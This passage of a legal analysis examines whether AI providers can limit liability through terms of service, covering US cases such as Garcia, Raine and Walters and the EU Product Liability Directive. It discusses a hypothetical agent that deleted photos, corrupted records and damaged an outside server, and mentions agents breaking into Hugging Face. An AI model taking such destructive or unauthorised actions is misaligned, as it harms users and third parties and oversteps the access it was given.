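The traditional rule favors providers when the harm comes from words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The judges worried that liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them.

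In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit also had to explain why other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. It compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use for its mechanical results, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be similar. Customers can use that comparison to argue that an AI agent that makes mistakes is a product, although AI providers can cite the same case to argue that a chatbot's advice is not.

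In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida made a related distinction for a chatbot app, Character.AI. The judge ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. Megan Garcia had sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been talking to characters on the app. Her complaint covered what the characters said and three design choices: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave characters human mannerisms, and offered no way to exclude indecent content. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

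The ruling let most of the case proceed, but it did not establish that the app was defective. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's early view, useful to later plaintiffs but not binding on other courts.

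The distinction between design and content is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to a book, because a publisher passes on what an author wrote, while a chatbot provider's own system generates the answer. A plaintiff could attribute almost any bad answer to a design choice, and the provider could respond that almost any such choice is a way of shaping expression.

In the hypothetical case, the agent that deleted the photos and corrupted the records looks most like a faulty tool, but the law gives the subscriber little help with those losses. Section 18 would set the terms aside for the injury, but the injury came from advice, which is the hardest thing to classify as a product. The subscriber would do better to focus on the design, such as a lack of safeguards on medical questions. A Florida pastor brought a similar complaint in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him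 to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

Fortnow and Kim would simplify matters by applying product liability law to all AI systems, tangible or not. Their best argument is that an online system can do at least as much harm as one built into a toy or a car.

### How OpenAI has used terms and warnings

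*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how a company can use its terms to defend against an injury claim. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents sued in August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, and called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

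In its November answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had broken the terms, which require users to follow policies against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes that part of the filing. OpenAI also relied on limited liability, according to the headline of Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". Carrier Management quotes him objecting that OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

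No court appears to have ruled on these defenses as of early December 2026. The limitation of liability looks like the weaker defense, because Raine was a minor and section 18 would not let the clause defeat a valid product claim. The misuse defense could survive even if the contract fails, because a jury may consider how someone used a product. But misuse is a poor defense when the maker could foresee it, and a company that bans a use in its policies and monitors conversations for it has foreseen it.

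Warnings worked better for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). When journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, it falsely stated that the plaintiff had accused radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) gives three grounds for the ruling, including that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact.

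Riehl was unusually well prepared to doubt the output. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew ChatGPT made things up, had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, and knew that the version he was using only had information from before the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. OpenAI would have a much harder case to defend if a reader believed the output and passed it on.

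The warnings could not have waived Walters's rights, because it was Riehl who was using ChatGPT. They helped OpenAI as evidence of what Riehl would believe, since a defamation claim depends on how a reader understands a statement. The same kind of evidence might weaken the injured subscriber's claim, because the subscriber chose to follow the advice. It would be much less useful against the claims for the photos or the server, because an agent can delete a file or damage a machine whether or not anyone believes what it writes.

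### The case for enforcing the clauses

The best argument for the clauses is that they keep prices down. At $20 a month, covering the $200,000 injury would take a year's payments from about 833 subscribers, and covering the corrupted records would take a year's payments from about 167. A provider that had to pay for business losses in full would need to charge everyone more, including people who use the service to plan holidays. It can't easily charge only riskier customers more, because it usually doesn't know whether a spreadsheet holds a shopping list or a company's payroll.

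General-purpose AI also has uses that its makers can't fully predict. Fortnow and Kim, who want courts to stop enforcing most of these terms, accept that Google should not have to pay for every misuse of its online spreadsheet. But they argue that ChatGPT is different because it produces its own content and makes significant errors. That is a good reason to hold a provider responsible for defects, but it doesn't show that the provider should cover every customer's lost profits. JURIST also quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that strict liability could discourage AI systems whose benefits are harder for courts to see than the injuries.

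These arguments are much stronger for financial losses than for injuries. A customer can back up business records and roughly estimate the cost of losing them, but few people could put a price on a serious injury when they sign up for a chatbot. Caps can also discourage people from bringing claims that the caps would not limit. Newman and Sawicki cite research suggesting that companies keep using unenforceable waivers partly because the waivers deter users from suing. Similarly, someone with a $200,000 injury might well give up after reading about a $240 cap.

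The clauses are easiest to defend when the customer is a large business, which can negotiate a higher cap, buy insurance, and test an agent before giving it access to anything important. The hypothetical subscriber also runs a business, but uses a personal account with standard terms and may have no insurance that covers an agent's mistakes.

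## Laws that override the terms in the EU and the United States

An American court would clearly set aside the provider's terms only for an injury to the subscriber, and only if the AI counted as a product. European lawmakers have answered more of these questions by statute. The Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) makes software makers strictly liable for certain harm to natural persons, and a contract cannot reduce that liability. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026.

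### What changed from the 1985 rules

Article 12 of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) already banned contract terms that limited or excluded a producer's liability to an injured person. But Article 2 defined products as movables and electricity, and did not mention software. According to the International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive*, lawyers agreed that the old rules covered software built into a physical object, but disagreed about software on its own. A company that sold only software could therefore argue that the ban did not apply to it.

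The new directive's decisive change is to name software as a product. It also drops two limits in the 1985 directive, which let governments cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical items at no less than 70 million ECU (the unit that preceded the euro) and set a threshold of 500 ECU for property damage. Article 15 now rules out caps on liability in both national law and contracts.

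### Whether a hosted agent is a product

Article 4 of the directive includes software in its definition of a product but does not define software. According to recital 13, in the directive's introduction, software includes AI systems, whether they run on a device, in the cloud or as software-as-a-service. Remote hosting makes it harder to treat the agent as goods in the United States, but it does not affect whether the agent is a product in the EU.

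The directive does not cover services themselves, so courts still have to distinguish a hosted program from a service that a company performs with one. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking who is using the software. A driver, for example, uses a car, while a taxi passenger buys a ride. The institute, an independent body of legal experts, looks at who chooses the software, decides when to run it, gives it instructions and checks the results. A consumer chatbot is a product under that test, although the institute calls its view tentative until the Court of Justice rules.

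An agent is probably a product too, because the subscriber chose it and set the task, and nobody at the provider checks the result. It fits the test slightly less well because it decides when to take each step and may finish before the subscriber sees anything. The directive treats the AI provider as the manufacturer. If the provider is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or authorized representative in the EU. The directive also covers free products if a company supplies them commercially.

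### Which losses count

Under Articles 5 and 6, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. Pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not qualify by themselves.

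If the subscriber lived in Berlin and the agent came onto the market after the start date, the four losses would come out like this:

| Loss | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Family photos, $3,000 | Yes, if the agent was defective | Private data that cost money to restore |
| Business records, $40,000 | No | Professional data |
| Injury, $200,000 | Possibly | A personal injury, but one that came from advice |
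| Outside company's server, $60,000 | No | The claimant is a company |

At most, $203,000 of the $303,000 qualifies. The photos would not qualify if the subscriber had a free backup, because there would be no financial loss, or if the subscriber also used them to advertise a business. The rule for physical property is less strict. If the agent ruined a laptop that the subscriber used for both work and family life, the laptop would qualify, but the business files on it would not. EU lawmakers justify the stricter rule for data as a way to avoid too many lawsuits.

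The subscriber and the server's owner would have to rely on contract law or national tort law to recover the excluded losses. The commercial addendum to OpenAI's European terms could still limit what the subscriber recovers for the business records.

### What the claimant must prove

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent therefore isn't defective merely because it writes useless reports. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability it has to keep learning. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior remains liable for harm the behavior causes. The acknowledgment in Anthropic's American terms about unintended actions would be little help against such a claim.

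Warnings also carry less weight. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and some misuse counts as foreseeable, such as the predictable behavior of children. That would weaken a misuse defense like the one OpenAI has raised in the *Raine* case. But Article 13 lets a court reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault, so a subscriber who ignored clear advice to see a doctor might still lose part of the $200,000.

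The European Law Institute cautions that harm alone does not prove a defect, because errors are constant and largely unavoidable in software. National courts will have to decide how many errors the public must tolerate, and the directive gives them little guidance.

The rules on evidence help claimants more. Article 9 lets the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the company fails to comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. An agent that deletes family photos when asked to sort invoices has probably malfunctioned in an obvious way.

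When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, without explaining how the model works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Bertuzzi (2024) reports in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* that Christiane Wendehorst, one of the European Law Institute paper's main authors, called the complexity rule a "loose cannon" because it is hard to predict how national courts will use it.

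### Updates, defenses and the ban on caps

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defense when the manufacturer still controls the software and the defect comes from the software itself, a faulty update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Providers can update their hosted models at any time, so this defense would rarely help them.

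The provider could still argue that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. AI providers are likely to try this because they often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. But under recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. A provider that cannot explain a defect may also still have been able to find it by testing.

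If the claim succeeds, Article 15 prevents the provider from using its contract to reduce what it owes. An "as is" clause, an exclusion of damages or a $240 cap would have no effect. The professional diligence clause in OpenAI's European consumer terms would also have no effect, because diligence is no defense to strict liability.

The ban protects only the injured person, so some indemnities may remain enforceable. Suppose a business user's agent injured a passerby, who then sued the provider. The provider would have to compensate the passerby in full, but depending on national law, it might then be able to claim reimbursement from the business user under the contract.

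### Whether harmful advice is a defect

The $200,000 injury is also the hardest loss to classify in Europe. In December 2016, an Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. In the *Krone* case, summarized in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *An article in a printed newspaper that provides inaccurate health advice* (2021), the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was a service and the paper was only its medium.

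The court was applying the 1985 directive, but recital 13 of the new one also says that information is not a product. AI companies could therefore argue that a model's output is only information. Bertuzzi replies that *Krone* concerned a finished product rather than a component, and that a model could count as a "related service", like the traffic data in a navigation system. These replies are stronger when a company has built the model into another product, such as a car, than when someone has asked a chatbot for medical advice.

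The European Law Institute addresses chatbots more directly, again using the horseradish example. If a platform only displays another user's mistaken recipe, it is passing on information, and *Krone* protects it. If an AI system writes its own recipe from several sources and gets the treatment time wrong, the software's own operation has caused the injury. The institute reaches the same result if the system shows only the mistaken recipe because it was trained to favor the longest treatment.

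This seems the better reading because a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, whereas a newspaper is the same object whatever advice it prints. Some cases would still be difficult, such as when a chatbot repeats a medical website's error word for word. The subscriber would also have to show that the advice caused the injury, even though they made the final decision to follow it. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on AI output, so a provider can still make the argument from *Krone*.

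### Open-source models and small suppliers

The European Union directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A supplier loses this exemption by charging for the software, or by taking personal data in exchange and using it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A volunteer who posts a model in a public repository would normally be exempt, but a company that posts one to attract customers to its paid service has a weaker case. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's exempt model into a commercial product, an injured person can claim from the manufacturer but not from the volunteer.

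Contracts can still limit liability between companies in the supply chain. An injured person can recover the full amount from the maker of the finished product, which may then seek reimbursement from the maker of a defective component. Article 12(2) lets the two companies agree in advance to waive this right of recourse if the component is software from a micro or small enterprise. The aim is to protect small software firms from claims they could not afford.

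Bertuzzi points out that large AI companies could also ask their customers for such waivers. Article 12(2) would not support a waiver in favor of a large company, but Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, which might allow one. A liability cap could have much the same effect. If a small app maker paid $200,000 to fully compensate a user injured by a faulty model, and had spent $5,000 on the model in the previous year, a cap of 12 months' fees might let it recover only $5,000 from the company that built the model. The app maker would then bear the other $195,000.

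### When the new rules begin

The original text applied to products that reached the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive covered products from before that date. A literal reading left products that arrived on December 9 covered by neither. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026", as the current European Union text shows.

The date a hosted model reaches the market is harder to determine. A kettle reaches the market when the manufacturer first supplies that particular kettle. A subscriber who joins on December 10 may be using a model that the provider launched in November, and the provider supplies no separate copy. The provider could argue that the 1985 rules apply to the model, which would reopen the old dispute about software.

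An update can bring a model under the new rules. Recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as newly on the market from the date of the change, even if the change came from an AI system's continuous learning. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also alters or increases the danger. Giving a chatbot control of the user's computer might qualify, unless the provider had planned for it from the start, but a routine bug fix would not. Whether an update was substantial should matter less as providers replace their models, but it could decide many of the earliest cases.

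### How far the member states have got

A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so the subscriber would sue under German law. The Bundestag passed Germany's law implementing the directive in October 2026, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It was officially published on October 27 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

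Austria was far behind. Januschewsky found that by December 4 the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on the justice ministry's draft had ended on November 12. The delay matters because a directive generally does not create obligations between private parties until a country turns it into national law. An Austrian user could ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allows, or seek compensation from the state for the delay. Either would be harder than a claim under the new German law.

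### The AI Liability Directive and the fight to revive it

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault in AI cases outside the product liability rules. That could have helped the company with the damaged server, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

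A year later, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" in a parliamentary debate on October 22. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the center-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety, and that parts of it are not yet in force.

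The division does not follow party lines exactly. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, named the center-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. Commission Executive Vice President Henna Virkkunen has said the AI Act is enough.

The new Product Liability Directive will treat defective AI much like a defective charger when it injures someone, so the charger comparison is weaker than it seems. The stronger argument for a new law is that the directive leaves out some victims and events. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the directive would have given Hugging Face no claim even if it had been in force, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it. The AI Act lets regulators fine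 providers, but the fines do not compensate victims. Kokalari has a better point about timing, since nobody yet knows how well either law works.

### Three American attempts

Nothing comparable to Article 15 applies to AI across the United States. Three texts have proposed narrower limits on disclaimers.

The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2010) lets vendors disclaim most implied warranties, but not the warranty that software they are paid for contains no material hidden defects they know about. This warranty could have helped Mortenson, since Timberline already knew about the bug. But the principles are not binding, and courts have made little use of them. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation jointly opposed the project. An AI provider could argue that its product's errors are not hidden, because its terms warn about them.

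In its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023, the Biden administration called for legislation that would stop software companies with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract, while protecting companies that followed secure development practices. Congress did not pass such a law before Biden left office in January 2025, and it appears not to have passed one since. The word "fully" would have left room for dispute, because a company that caps its liability at $100 still accepts some liability.

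The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closest to the European approach. It would treat AI systems as products, create a federal product liability claim, and restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Courts would decide which liability caps are unreasonable, whereas Article 15 bans all caps for the claims it covers. The European Law Institute listed the bill as pending in June 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027.

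State lawmakers have mostly addressed narrower problems. A New York Senate bill, S7263, would make companies liable when their chatbots give advice that only a licensed professional may give. Companies could not disclaim that liability merely by telling users they are talking to a machine, but the bill's wording does not clearly prohibit a dollar cap on liability. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It does not void disclaimers, so a provider in California can still rely on its contract where other law allows.
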